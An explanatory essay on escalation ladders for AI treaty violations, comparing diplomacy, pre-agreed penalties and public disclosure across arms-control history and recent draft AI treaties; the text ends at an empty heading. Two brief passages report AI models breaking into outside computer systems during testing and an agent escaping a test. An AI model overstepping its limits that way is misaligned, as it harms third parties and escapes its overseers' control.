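# Escalation Ladders for AI Treaty Violations: Diplomacy, Agreed Consequences and Public Disclosure

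## What happens after a violation is detected

An escalation ladder is a treaty's sequence of responses to violations, from mild to severe, with rules for moving from one step to the next. Arms control has long needed such ladders, and so would any treaty that limits frontier AI (the most capable models of the day). If inspectors find that a country has trained a bigger model than the treaty allows, someone has to decide what happens to that country and who else is told.

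In a 1961 *Foreign Affairs* article, "After Detection—What?", the American strategist Fred Iklé, who later ran the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, argued that detecting violations is not enough. Governments were then debating a nuclear test ban, and mostly discussed how to detect cheating. Iklé wrote that a government may expect to be caught and cheat anyway, if it thinks it can "discourage, circumvent, or absorb our reaction". *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"* (Roberts, 2001) quotes the passage at length.

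*The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements* (Iklé, 1960), a RAND Corporation memorandum, sorts reactions to a violation into four kinds: world opinion, the political reaction of the injured country, military measures that restore the situation as it would have been without the treaty, and measures that go further. Iklé was pessimistic about most of them. According to Roberts, he expected economic and political sanctions to work better on cautious violators than on adventurous ones, doubted that the injured country would maintain them once they interfered with policies it cared about more, and thought world opinion was powerless partly because "memory is so short".

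Some of this is now out of date. By 2001 the United States had joined more than 30 arms control measures, and many of them came with institutions that Iklé had not foreseen, such as the standing US–Soviet commission that handled compliance questions from 1972 and the agency that investigates alleged breaches of the chemical weapons ban. States still cheated in every decade that Roberts examined. NIPP's *Securing Compliance With Arms Control Agreements* later revisited Iklé's question through four cases: the Versailles treaty, the Soviet radar at Krasnoyarsk, Iraq and North Korea.

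### What an AI treaty could limit, and what verification delivers

An AI treaty could cap the computation used to train a single model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual arithmetic operations a chip performs. It could require states to declare their large data centres or report where their advanced chips are. It could also bar developers from deploying a model until it has passed certain tests.

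Training compute gets the most attention because large training runs need thousands of chips, a lot of power and a building to house them, which makes them hard to hide. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) describes a hypothetical agreement between the United States and China that requires each side to declare in advance any training run above a set amount of computation and prohibits unmonitored runs of that size. Laboratories and cloud providers would keep tamper-evident records. A jointly run secretariat would compare those records with chip inventories and ask for access when it found discrepancies.

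Monitoring can turn up a discrepancy, an ambiguous finding or proof of a violation. If a state has declared 50,000 chips and its suppliers' export records imply 52,000, that is a discrepancy. The missing chips may be broken, stolen, miscounted or running in a hidden cluster. If satellite images show an undeclared building with the cooling and power supply of a data centre, and the state describes it as a factory, that is an ambiguous finding, which suggests a violation without establishing one. Proof would be something like authenticated logs of a run above the cap, or inspectors finding a hall full of undeclared chips.

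Deciding how much doubt to accept is partly a political matter. In early 1963 the United States wanted seven on-site inspections a year under a nuclear test ban, because seismology could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake. The Soviet Union was offering three. Daley points out that both numbers were political judgements about tolerable uncertainty, not seismological findings. The two sides never agreed on a number, and the treaty they signed that year did not cover underground tests.

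Some unwelcome events would not be violations. Training methods keep getting more efficient, so a run that stays under the treaty's compute cap may still produce the kind of model the cap was meant to prevent. An escalation ladder would not help in that case, and the parties would have to change the rule.

### Who broke the rule, and how

A state that files its chip inventory three weeks late and a state that secretly trains a model at ten times the cap have both violated the treaty. Any sensible escalation ladder has to treat these violations differently, and the size of the breach is only one reason.

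Late or sloppy paperwork usually calls for a reminder, and perhaps for help. Roberts separates the job of gaining compliance from willing states from that of gaining it from unwilling ones, and a government short of trained staff belongs with the willing. (If the declarations are late every time, and always for the same site, one starts to wonder.)

Obstruction is harder to deal with because a state that turns inspectors away breaks its duty to admit them and also prevents anyone from establishing what is at the site. If the treaty punishes obstruction less severely than a proven breach, a state with something to hide will choose obstruction. The penalty for obstruction therefore has to be nearly as severe as the penalty for whatever violation it might conceal.

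Companies train most frontier models, but a treaty binds states, so states have to bind the companies through national law. Under international law, a government is not automatically responsible for what a company does. It is responsible if it directed or controlled the conduct, or if it failed in a duty of its own, such as a treaty duty to license and supervise large training runs. The company may not have intended the breach either. In the summer of 2026, models from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into outside systems during testing, and some of the targets never noticed, according to PYMNTS's *AI Giants Sign White House's Safety Pact With No Penalties Attached*. Under a treaty, the natural first step after such an event would be to ask the company's home government what it knew and what it intends to do.

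Iklé had in mind a deliberate breach by the state itself. The government has weighed the treaty against what it could gain by cheating, and an offer of technical assistance will not change its decision.

### Three responses

The other parties can ask the suspected violator for an explanation, request a visit or negotiate a remedy. They can apply consequences set out in the treaty, which all parties know in advance. Daley suggests enhanced inspection and the suspension of reciprocal market access as examples, and existing drafts of AI treaties contain others. The parties or the treaty's own agency can also publish what verification found and let other governments, investors and voters react.

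Public disclosure can accompany any step on the ladder, from diplomacy to agreed consequences. An agency might announce its first query, keep quiet until sanctions begin, or settle the matter in private and publish a summary a year later. Talks and penalties can also be used together. Roberts recounts that Robert Gallucci, who negotiated with North Korea for the United States in the nuclear crisis of the 1990s, credited sanctions with helping to bring North Korea's leaders to the decisions that Washington wanted.

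### When the treaty is silent

If a treaty leaves all of this out, general international law applies. The main rule is Article 60 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (1969), on "material breach". A breach is material if the state repudiates the treaty without legal grounds or violates a provision "essential to the accomplishment of the object or purpose of the treaty". Read literally, the test for violations depends on the importance of the provision rather than the size of the violation, so slightly exceeding a compute cap might qualify, while filing many reports late might not.

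In a treaty between two states, a material breach by one lets the other suspend or terminate the treaty, in whole or in part. With more parties it gets complicated:

- All the other parties, if they agree unanimously, may suspend or terminate the treaty, either with the violator alone or for everybody.
- A party that the breach specially affects may suspend the treaty between itself and the violator.
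- Any other party may suspend its own obligations if the treaty is of a kind where one state's material breach radically changes the position of all the rest. The lawyers who drafted the rule had disarmament treaties in mind, and an AI treaty would probably be similar.

A state that wants to use Article 60 must normally notify the others and give them three months to object, except in cases of special urgency. Three months is a long time in AI. A bigger problem is that Article 60 releases the injured states from their own promises, so they could lawfully respond to one oversized training run by starting their own.

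Countermeasures are the other default. A wronged state may take these normally unlawful acts, such as withholding trade benefits owed under a different agreement, to bring the violator back into compliance. (Withdrawing a benefit the state never owed is merely unfriendly and needs no special justification.) The International Law Commission, the United Nations body that drafts and codifies rules of international law, set out the conditions in its 2001 articles on state responsibility. The wronged state must first call on the violator to stop and offer to negotiate, although it may take urgent steps to protect its rights in the meantime. Its measures must be proportionate to the injury, must not involve force, should be reversible as far as possible, and must end when the violator complies. If there was no violation, the countermeasure is itself a breach, so a state has a serious reason to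 hesitate when the finding is ambiguous.

### The compliance condition

A simple inequality captures Iklé's argument. Let *G* be what a state gains by cheating, *p* the probability that the others detect the cheating and respond to it, *S* the cost of their sanctions and *R* the cost to the state's reputation. Cheating does not pay if

$$G < p\,(S + R)$$

Take a gain of 10 (in whatever units) and a probability of 0.9. Then *S* + *R* has to exceed 10/0.9, or about 11.1.

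*p* combines the chance that a violation is detected with the chance that the other parties respond, so a treaty with excellent detection can still deter badly. If the chance of detection is 0.9 but the others respond to only half of what they detect, *p* falls to 0.45 and the penalty must exceed 22.2. Perfect detection would lower that threshold only to 20, while a certain response would bring it back to 11.1.

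The inequality also shows why responses that merely restore the balance are too weak. Suppose the others answer a violation by catching up, so that the violator loses exactly the 10 it gained. Its expected loss is 0.9 × 10 = 9, so cheating still comes out ahead by 1, and the same is true in its favor for any *p* below 1. Iklé, quoted by Roberts, described the cheat's view of this wager as "heads you lose, tails we're even". Suspension under Article 60 has the same weakness unless the violator was getting something valuable out of the treaty.

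Nobody can measure these quantities precisely, and deterrence depends on what the would-be cheat believes about them. The formula also assumes a government that cares only about average outcomes, not about risk. Two of the terms look especially unreliable for AI. The first is *G*, the gain from cheating. Daley allows that a large enough lead in frontier AI might confer a lasting and decisive advantage, and no penalty below 1,111 will deter a government that puts its gain at 1,000. The second is the chance of a response, because responding hurts the responders too, and states are unlikely to join a coalition to punish a breach that does not threaten them. Roberts observed that Middle Eastern states took little interest in North Korea's nuclear violations and East Asian states took little in Iraq's.

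### Where things stand in December 2026

No AI treaty with verified limits on frontier models is in force, so none of these measures can be applied yet. Governments and companies have produced a series of voluntary commitments and one treaty, which still needs ratifications.

President Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX's xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, dated 29 September 2026, according to WBOI's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). It calls for each company to have internal controls, an independent external auditor and a board committee to read the auditors' reports. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but Eastland notes in *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures* that it has no legal weight. PYMNTS adds that it carries no penalties and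 no duty to publish audit results. In Homeland Security Newswire's *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, a former official of the US committee that screens foreign investments points out that the companies "believe" each of them "should" adopt the controls, and that the word "will" appears only where they promise to meet regularly.

On 3 December the companies added deadlines to the accord, agreeing to form internal teams and hire external auditors by the end of the month, and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027, according to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. The published deadlines make it easier to see who is late, but there are no consequences attached to missing them.

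France led a second effort, a declaration of 9 November 2026 signed by governments and companies. NTV's *Bazı ülkeler ve teknoloji şirketlerinden yapay zeka adımı. Güvenlik bildirimi imzalandı* (2026), relying on the Canadian prime minister's office, lists Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands, Norway and ten companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI. Global News also lists Japan. The signatories promise a common framework for managing risk, a public repository of non-sensitive risk assessments, and early warning of "serious cyber and AI control incidents". The text is non-binding, and the French presidency's announcement included no timetable or sanctions regime, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026).

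The treaty is the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, which opened for signature in September 2024. In October 2026, the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* page listed 21 signatories, including the United States but not China, and one ratification, by the European Union on 15 May. According to LexBlog, the convention enters into force three months after five signatories have ratified it, at least three of them Council of Europe member states, so it cannot take effect before 2027. Even in force, it would not serve the purpose discussed here, because it protects human rights, democracy and the rule of law and contains no compute limits or inspections. Hoxtell (2025), in *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation*, expects exemptions for most private-sector activity to weaken it.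 Its Conference of the Parties would interpret the text and monitor how states implement it, but would not be a court or have the power to impose sanctions, according to Portfolio's *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026).

More than twenty countries signed a declaration, launched by Finland and Norway on 21 September 2026, that proposes a global regulator for frontier AI under the United Nations. As of 24 September, the United States and China, whose companies build most frontier models, had not signed, nor had Britain, France or India, according to Channelnews' *Plus de 20 pays signent une déclaration appelant à une régulation mondiale* (2026).

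## The response steps proposed for AI agreements

The few detailed proposals for responding to AI treaty violations come from researchers. In May 2025, the research agenda *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* still listed "What does the escalation ladder look like?" among its open questions. It suggested that the US government should work out how to respond to violations, because the government has most of the relevant expertise.

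Researchers have worked much more on catching violators than on responding to them. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) compared eight proposals for verifying and enforcing AI agreements, and found that six of the proposals include challenge inspections (short-notice visits to a suspected site). They divide an agreement into its rules, the institutions that settle disputes and penalise violations, and the technical mechanisms that detect or prevent violations, but they compare only the mechanisms.

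### The MIRI draft

The most complete proposal for the institutions is a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation that wants the world to halt work on superintelligence until someone can build it safely. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and put runs above 10^22 FLOP under international monitoring. The ban would cover training runs of a size that developers already carry out. Scher and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s (about $500,000 worth in 2025) would have to be kept in a declared and monitored building.

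An earlier version, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, is on the website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The two versions set the same deadlines and list the same penalties, but differ on who decides and who gets to see the evidence.

The November 2025 report proposes an Executive Council, initially made up of the United States and China, to approve inspections and decide whether a party has broken the agreement. A Coalition Technical Body, under a Director-General, would coordinate the monitoring and collect the information.

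Under Article XI, a state with a concern starts the response by notifying the other state, the Director-General and the Council at the same time. It does not have to allege a violation, since the article also covers "ambiguous situations". The other state must acknowledge the notice within 36 hours and provide clarification within 5 days. The article draws on the Chemical Weapons Convention, which allows up to 10 days for clarification. Scher and colleagues chose 5 days because digital developments spread quickly, and they suspect that even this may be too long.

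If the answer does not settle the matter, the first state can take it to the Council. The Council can share what it knows, ask the Technical Body for more documents, hold closed technical sessions or order a challenge inspection. Once the Council orders an inspection, the host country has 24 hours to open the site. Meanwhile, other parties may watch the site, and their officials may search people and vehicles leaving it. Both the host country and the state that asked for the inspection must approve the inspectors. The draft allows at most 20 challenge inspections a year in any one country, unless the Council changes the limit.

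A state can skip the five days and request an inspection directly under Article X if it has credible information about dangerous AI activities. But neither article sets a deadline for the Council to approve an inspection or rule on a violation. Inspectors could be inside the building six days after the first notice if the Council decides at once, but it could take six months if the Council is slow.

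After finding a violation, the Council may require more monitoring or restrictions on the violator's AI activities, require it to give up AI hardware, call for sanctions, or recommend "Protective Actions", which can include military force. These steps run roughly from mild to severe, but the Council doesn't have to start with the mild ones, so they are more a list of options than an escalation ladder. The same options apply to retaliating against whistleblowers and leaking their names. A sensible Council would treat those violations differently from a secret training run, but the text contains no guidance on how.

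Some measures apply before any finding of a violation. The Technical Body can pause a monitored training run if the model shows worrying capabilities or behaviour. A party that discovers a run above the cap must report and halt it, and the run may resume only with the Technical Body's approval. If the monitors cannot establish what chips are being used for, the owner must switch them off, and the monitors keep checking that they stay off. This rule avoids a lot of argument about proof, because uncertainty about the chips' use is enough to require the owner to shut them down.

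### Protective Actions

Article XII defines Protective Actions broadly enough to include cyber sabotage, the seizure of chip clusters and military strikes on AI hardware. It treats them as a last resort, so outside emergencies a state should first try other measures, such as trade or asset restrictions, visa bans or an appeal to the UN Security Council.

A state can act without the Council's permission if it has "credible evidence" that someone is developing superintelligence, or is about to, in violation of the agreement. Its action must be necessary and proportionate, and the other parties promise not to retaliate against measured actions. The Council reviews each action and, if it finds one unjustified, can apply the measures listed in Article XI to the state that took it.

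The draft treaty allows Protective Actions on evidence that someone is building superintelligence, which it defines as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Article II makes this test much easier to meet, because any AI development that exceeds the training limits without authorisation "shall be assumed to have the aim of creating artificial superintelligence". If a company misjudged a training run and used 1.1 × 10^24 FLOP, 10% over the cap, the treaty, read literally, would presume that the company was trying to build superintelligence, and Protective Actions would become available. Proportionality ought to rule out an air strike. The treaty probably does need some presumption of this kind, since nobody could otherwise prove what a half-finished training run was for, but it leaves proportionality as the main safeguard against treating a careless overrun like a deliberate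 attempt to build superintelligence.

A violator could not escape Protective Actions by leaving the treaty, since they still apply to states that have withdrawn. A withdrawing state must also give 12 months' notice and, during that time, hand over its covered chips or make them permanently inoperable.

### A council of two or a council of fifteen

The Council in the If Anyone Builds It version consists of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten elected states. A majority can order an inspection or find a violation, so an accused member has only one of the 15 votes.

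The November report replaces this with consensus between the United States and China. Scher and colleagues argue that no agreement is viable without both countries and that a small Council can respond faster. They leave room to add members later.

This is a serious problem when one of the two is the suspect. Suppose Chinese satellite images show a building in Nevada that looks like an undeclared data centre. The United States replies within five days that it is a warehouse, and China asks for a challenge inspection. The text doesn't require the United States to abstain, so it can block the inspection by withholding its consent. It can also stop the Council from finding a violation, and without a finding the response options in Article XI are unavailable.

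China could still use its own intelligence services, whose independent verification work Article X protects, and impose its own sanctions. It could also take Protective Actions, which need no vote. So when the suspect is the United States or China, the draft's first step (the request for clarification) and last step (force) still work, but every collective step in between requires the suspect's consent. Against a third country, the ladder works as written as long as the United States and China agree.

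### What stays secret

Under the If Anyone Builds It version, the treaty's agency keeps information about declared training runs to itself unless it determines that a run violates the treaty. It then gives every party's government enough information to judge for itself whether there was a violation, but the public does not see the evidence.

The November report does not include that rule. The Technical Body routinely shares data on declared runs with the United States and China, and it may not filter or withhold anything from either. Other parties see sensitive material if the Council invites them to its deliberations. A small country asked to join sanctions might therefore have to take the word of the two largest AI powers.

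Both versions keep most other information confidential. Inspectors pass on to the Council only what is relevant to the agreement, and whistleblowers can report anonymously. MIRI's *Summary* of the report describes the details of model tests as secret by default. The Director-General can release detailed information to the parties or the public if doing so may be necessary to reduce the chance of human extinction from advanced AI. That standard seems hard to meet in an ordinary case, such as 2,000 chips missing from an inventory.

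A state that takes a Protective Action must publish a statement at the start, or as soon as security permits, that gives the purpose of the action, identifies the activities and assets it is targeting, sets conditions for stopping and promises to stop once they are met. Articles X to XIII do not similarly require a public announcement of a complaint, the result of an inspection or even a finding of violation. The first official account of a violation might therefore come from the state that has just attacked the violator. However, Scher and colleagues note that the Council's recommendations could go to the UN General Assembly and Security Council, as under the Chemical Weapons Convention, which would bring some cases into the open sooner.

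### When the evidence is ambiguous

The MIRI draft has little between asking for clarification and sending inspectors. A RAND working paper fills in some of that gap. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, are mostly concerned with the technology of verification, but a short appendix deals with ambiguous findings, such as a whistleblower's hint or an anomaly in a technical test that could have an innocent explanation. They propose five responses, in rising order of severity:

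1. Ask for clarification. They cite arms control research that favours a standing commission of experts, which can deal with misunderstandings promptly.
2. Investigate the suspicious company, site or activity more intensively, for example by interviewing more staff or sampling more chips. The suspect shares the cost, so it has a reason to keep its records in order.
3. Use more intrusive methods than the agreement normally allows.
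4. In extreme cases, demand that the suspect switch off some or all of its AI clusters during the investigation.
5. Apply part of a penalty, or apply the whole penalty with some probability.

In the third step, the suspect gives up some secrecy. In normal operation, software would run the compliance tests and might report only a pass or a fail. During an investigation, the tests could be set to report more. People could then examine the suspect's declarations, starting with the suspect's own employees and possibly ending with foreign inspectors who read its code. By that point the suspect would have lost the confidentiality that was its reason for accepting verification.

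A pause is expensive. Baker and colleagues elsewhere price an H100 chip at $2 an hour, so switching off 100,000 of them for two weeks would waste about $67 million of computing. A pause also assures the other side only that no violation is continuing on the declared clusters. A state with a hidden cluster could switch off everything it had declared and carry on training.

Partial penalties defend against a state that commits many small violations and keeps each one ambiguous. Suppose each violation is worth 1 to the state, the evidence each time makes a violation 20% likely, and the full penalty is 12. If the treaty punishes only proven violations, the state gains 10 from ten violations and receives no penalty. If the treaty applies 20% of the full penalty each time, the penalties total 10 × 0.2 × 12 = 24, and the state has a net loss of 14. However, an innocent state with ten unexplained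 anomalies also receives penalties totalling 24.

Baker and colleagues make two useful suggestions for deciding who is to blame. First, an agreement could presume that a state that refuses to cooperate has committed the underlying violation, and could also make the refusal itself a violation. This would remove much of the incentive to obstruct inspectors. Second, an agreement could require both the host government and the cloud provider that owns the chips to report violations by companies, since either should normally notice a violation before foreign verifiers do. A government's report would then identify the company as the guilty party, while its silence would make it look complicit. The weakness is that a government would also look complicit if it had simply missed the violation.

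They cover responses to serious violations in a single row of a table of broader problems. The options include reciprocal non-compliance, sanctions, export controls, withdrawing security guarantees or shared AI benefits, and cyber or physical attacks. They hope the threat of these measures will be enough to deter violations, because carrying out any of them would hurt both sides. They do not say which option fits which violation. They also leave open who decides, because their generic "Verifier" could be an international agency or a rival government.

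### Agreeing the consequences in advance

Daley wants the parties to decide what counts as a significant breach, and what follows from one, before the agreement starts. The challenge process would have to be fast, and monitoring would have to work while a model is still in training. If monitors catch a prohibited run only after the developer has trained and copied the model, the discovery comes too late to serve as a warning.

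Daley's hypothetical agreement prohibits hiding a very large training run, whereas MIRI's draft bans the run itself. A state caught hiding a run can repair some of the damage by then declaring it and admitting inspectors. Enhanced inspection therefore suits this offence fairly well, because it gives the other side the information the violator withheld. The threat to suspend market access gives the violator a reason to accept the inspectors.

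Under MIRI's cap, admitting a violation late does little to repair it, because the prohibited model already exists. The responses listed in Article XI include giving up hardware but do not mention the model. The list is not exhaustive, so the Council could presumably order the model's deletion, but checking that no copies survive would be harder.

Daley does not say which consequences would follow which breaches, or whom the two governments would trust to judge ambiguous evidence. Agreeing on the consequences in advance does not settle who should judge, because they apply only after someone has found a breach.

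Other proposals give less detail on the response. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) proposed a cap of 10^24 FLOP two years before the MIRI report. States would report suspected dangerous AI development to the UN Security Council, investigate credible threats and settle disputes by negotiation or other peaceful means. They would also have to rehearse emergency plans for halting a training run or withdrawing access to a model. The draft leaves the enforcement agency to later negotiations, sets no deadlines for answering an accusation and lists no penalties.

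The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025), from a programme led by researchers at the Chinese Academy of Sciences and the University of Cambridge, recommends rapid multinational protocols for extreme risks, such as suspending risky experiments, halting the deployment of models and freezing financial flows. These measures would apply in an emergency whether or not anyone had broken a rule, so they are not a system of penalties.

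*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) describes a kind of agreement in which states use devices built into AI hardware to verify what each other's chips are doing. If a state cheats, the others retaliate by other means and probably stop complying themselves. This is close to what the Vienna Convention already permits after a material breach. It gives states an incentive to comply, but because the main threat is to end the agreement, it is a poor response to a minor violation such as a late chip inventory.

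Some proposals would build the penalty into the chips. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) suggests revoking the licences that chips would need to operate. Four of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared include kill switches.

### The proposals compared

| Proposal | Trigger | Who decides | Standard of proof | Deadlines | Response | What becomes public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
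| Scher and colleagues | Any concern about compliance; for force, activity aimed at superintelligence | US and China by consensus; any party alone for Protective Actions | "Credible" information or evidence; none given for a finding of violation | 36 hours to acknowledge, 5 days to clarify, 24 hours to open a site; none for the Council | More monitoring, surrender of hardware, call for sanctions, Protective Actions | A statement with each Protective Action; other details at the Director-General's discretion |
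| If Anyone Builds It | Same | Majority of a 15-member council; any party alone for Protective Actions | Same | Same | Same | Same; all parties, though not the public, also get evidence on a declared run that breaks the rules |
| Baker and colleagues, on ambiguous findings | Inconclusive evidence | An unspecified "Verifier"; the enforcing parties for penalties | None, by design | None | Clarification, focused investigation, intrusive methods, pauses, partial penalties | Not specified |
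| Daley | A large run that is undeclared or unmonitored | Not settled; a joint secretariat compares records and requests access | For the parties to agree | "Rapid", without a figure | Enhanced inspection, suspended market access | Not specified |
| Miotti | Suspected dangerous AI development | Security Council receives reports; parties settle disputes themselves | Suspicion for a report, a credible threat for an investigation | None | Investigation, negotiation, emergency shutdown plans | Not specified |

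### What the drafts leave undefined

MIRI's Council can "call for" sanctions, but the draft does not specify their scale, their duration or the industries they would hit, and it does not oblige any party to take part. A government deciding whether to cheat has to estimate the cost of sanctions, *S* in the compliance condition, and may well guess low because every other state will decide for itself whether joining in is worth the expense. Scher and colleagues present their text as an illustration for negotiators to revise, so the gap is not exactly an oversight. But they give provisional numbers for compute limits, chip clusters and reply times, and could have done the same for sanctions.

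The standard of proof is nearly as vague. The draft allows a challenge inspection on credible information and a military strike on credible evidence, but it defines neither term. It states no standard for the Council's finding of a violation, which comes between the inspection and the strike.

False alarms get little attention. If a state switches off its clusters for two weeks and investigators find nothing, the pause will still have cost a great deal of money. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that a pause is expensive but do not say who should pay for it. Making the accuser pay part of the cost would discourage frivolous accusations, but probably also some justified ones from poorer states.

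The MIRI draft says little about how a violator can return to good standing. It requires Protective Actions to end when the coalition certifies that the dangerous activity has stopped, when the violator has verifiably surrendered or destroyed the relevant hardware, or when the acting state decides that the threat has abated. It sets no such conditions for ending the milder penalties. A government that has admitted a violation, closed the site and handed over 10,000 chips cannot tell from the text when the extra monitoring will stop, whether it will get any chips back, or who can lift the sanctions. That gives it less reason to admit a violation in the first place. General international law is clearer because it requires countermeasures to end once the violator complies.

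Baker and colleagues don't describe how a response would end either, and neither does Daley. A rule for ending a precautionary pause, at least, would be easy to write. The clusters would come back on when the investigators finish or after a fixed number of days, whichever is sooner, unless the Council votes to extend the pause.

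## The case for starting with confidential diplomacy

Both the MIRI draft and Baker et al. begin the response to a suspected violation with a private request for clarification. This is a sensible first step if most violations are mistakes. The best-known case that they are comes from Chayes and Chayes, who made it in *On Compliance* (1993) and expanded it in a book, *The New Sovereignty* (1995). Scholars call their position the managerial school because it treats non-compliance as a problem to manage rather than an offence to punish.

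### Why states break rules they meant to keep

The argument starts with officials, who don't have time to recalculate every day whether each treaty still serves their country's interests. They mostly follow the existing rules, and a colleague who proposes an outright violation has to work hard to persuade them. States also choose which treaties to join, usually after negotiations in which they learn what terms they can accept. Chayes and Chayes therefore suspect bad terms more than disobedient parties when violations of a treaty are widespread. They also consider military and economic sanctions costly and hard to organise, and doubt that they work.

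Chayes and Chayes attribute most apparent violations to three causes, one of which is unclear rules. Suppose a treaty caps each training run at 10^24 FLOP, and a company spends 8 × 10^23 on a base model and another 4 × 10^23 on reinforcement learning, in which the model practises tasks and receives rewards for success. The company is 20% over the cap if the two stages count as one run, but within it if they count as separate runs. More detailed drafting would settle this case, but Chayes and Chayes point out that detail also creates loopholes, as in the US tax code.

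Private interpretations of a treaty don't help much. In the 1980s, the Reagan administration checked its missile defence tests against internal rules meant to keep them within the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty. The rules were secret, so Soviet lawyers had not approved them, and Chayes and Chayes doubt that Washington would have accepted Soviet tests on the same terms. A government with its own secret method of counting FLOP would have the same problem.

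Limited capacity also causes violations. Any government can refrain from testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, but cutting sulphur dioxide emissions by 30% is harder because the state has to write and enforce rules for power stations and drivers. Complying with an AI treaty would mostly be hard in the same way, since companies train the models.

The last cause is lack of time, since a country that has never tracked its chips cannot produce an accurate inventory a month after the treaty takes effect.

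Chayes and Chayes compare these explanations to defences in a court case. A state offers one in good faith, and if the other states accept it, then strictly speaking there was no violation.

Chayes and Chayes say that states violate treaties deliberately "only infrequently", but their evidence is thin. They appeal to "a passing familiarity with foreign affairs" and to a survey of two hundred years of American foreign relations by the political scientist Robert Keohane, who found only 40 interesting cases in which the United States seriously considered breaking an inconvenient commitment. They also concede that nobody can measure the general level of compliance, and call the tendency to comply an assumption. The enforcement school replies that states comply easily with treaties that require little of them. Some violations fit none of the three causes. The 1999 Gothenburg Protocol on air pollution,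 for example, was clear and gave its parties enough time, and politically capable states complied no better than the rest.

For AI, the frequency of deliberate violations matters less than how serious they are. If 49 out of 50 violations are clerical and the other is a secret training run, the managerial school is right about the typical violation, but the treaty can still fail.

### Which AI violations fit

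The theory fits cases such as miscounted compute, a company that exceeds the cap without its government's knowledge, or an AI agent that escapes from a test and breaks into a foreign computer system. The useful responses are a shared counting rule, help with setting up a chip registry, or pressure on the home government to pass a licensing law. Penalties might make a careless government more careful, but they cannot deter a violation that the government did not choose to commit.

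The case for starting with confidential diplomacy doesn't fit a concealed state programme, because the government understands the rule, can obey it and has decided not to. Asking for clarification may even help the government, because the question reveals which building the other side's satellites have found.

Honest mistakes and deliberate violations can look the same at first. Suppose verification turns up 20 discrepancies in a year, and 18 are honest mistakes. Starting each case with a public accusation would wrong 18 parties in order to reach the two that cheated. If the first step is a private question instead, the only drawbacks are that the two cheaters gain time by giving bad answers and may be alerted to hide their violations better. Asking privately first is therefore the better choice as long as the delay is short.

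Staying silent about a possible violation is worse than asking about it. The ABM Treaty required early-warning radars to be on the periphery of the country, but the Soviet Union placed some as far as 400 kilometres from the border. The United States did not react. According to Chayes and Chayes, some observers thought this lack of reaction contributed to the Soviet decision to build the next radar at Krasnoyarsk, about 700 kilometres from the nearest border.

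### The Standing Consultative Commission

The United States and the Soviet Union had a private forum for questions about compliance with their arms control agreements. In May 1972 the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) produced the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty and an Interim Agreement that froze the number of long-range missile launchers. In December the two governments created the Standing Consultative Commission to deal with compliance under both, including "situations which may be considered ambiguous". Each side appointed a commissioner, supported by diplomats, military officers and technical experts. The commission met in Geneva at least twice a year, and neither side could publish the proceedings without the other's consent.

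The State Department published a summary of the commission's cases in July 1979. They included:

- **New silos.** In 1973 the United States detected Soviet silos of an unfamiliar design, at a time when the Interim Agreement prohibited new launchers. The Soviet side explained that they were launch-control centres. The United States kept watching, and by 1977 it agreed.
- **A suspicious radar.** A Soviet air-defence radar seemed to be tracking ballistic missiles during tests, which might have been a way to develop a forbidden missile defence. The American side raised the matter and the activity soon stopped. The two sides later agreed on what would count as such a test.
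- **Late dismantling.** In 1976 the Soviet Union admitted that it had not dismantled 41 old launchers on time. It promised to finish by June and accepted an American demand that no more submarines carrying the replacement missiles begin sea trials until then. It did both.
- **American shelters.** The United States had put opaque covers over missile silos during construction work, although the Interim Agreement prohibited deliberate concealment from satellites. After Soviet complaints it made the covers smaller. The SALT II treaty of 1979, which never entered into force, would have banned such shelters over silos if they impeded verification.

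The dismantling case is probably the most useful for AI. The Soviet Union faced no sanctions, but it could not benefit from the new missiles until it had given up the old ones. Similarly, an AI treaty could bar a state with an overdue chip inventory from starting any large training run until it submits one.

Privacy helped both sides. The Soviet Union could explain a military site to the Americans without explaining it to everyone else, and the United States could ask about the site without publishing its satellite images. Either side could also change its behaviour without appearing to give in.

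The summary came out just after President Carter signed SALT II, when the administration wanted the Senate to approve the treaty, so the State Department had a reason to show the commission at its best. Still, Chayes and Chayes judge that every Soviet arms control violation alleged in the annual American charges, except the Krasnoyarsk radar, was open to reasonable dispute. The radar was also the commission's great failure. The commission had no judge or inspectors, so it could do nothing when the two sides simply disagreed. In 1985 the US defence secretary, Caspar Weinberger, called the commission an "Orwellian memory-hole" for American concerns.

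The commission's successes also depended on satellites, which could show whether a radar had stopped operating or a silo had been removed. Satellites can show that a data centre is running, but not what it is training. An AI commission would therefore need access to logs and sites to check the explanations governments gave it.

### The Montreal Protocol procedure

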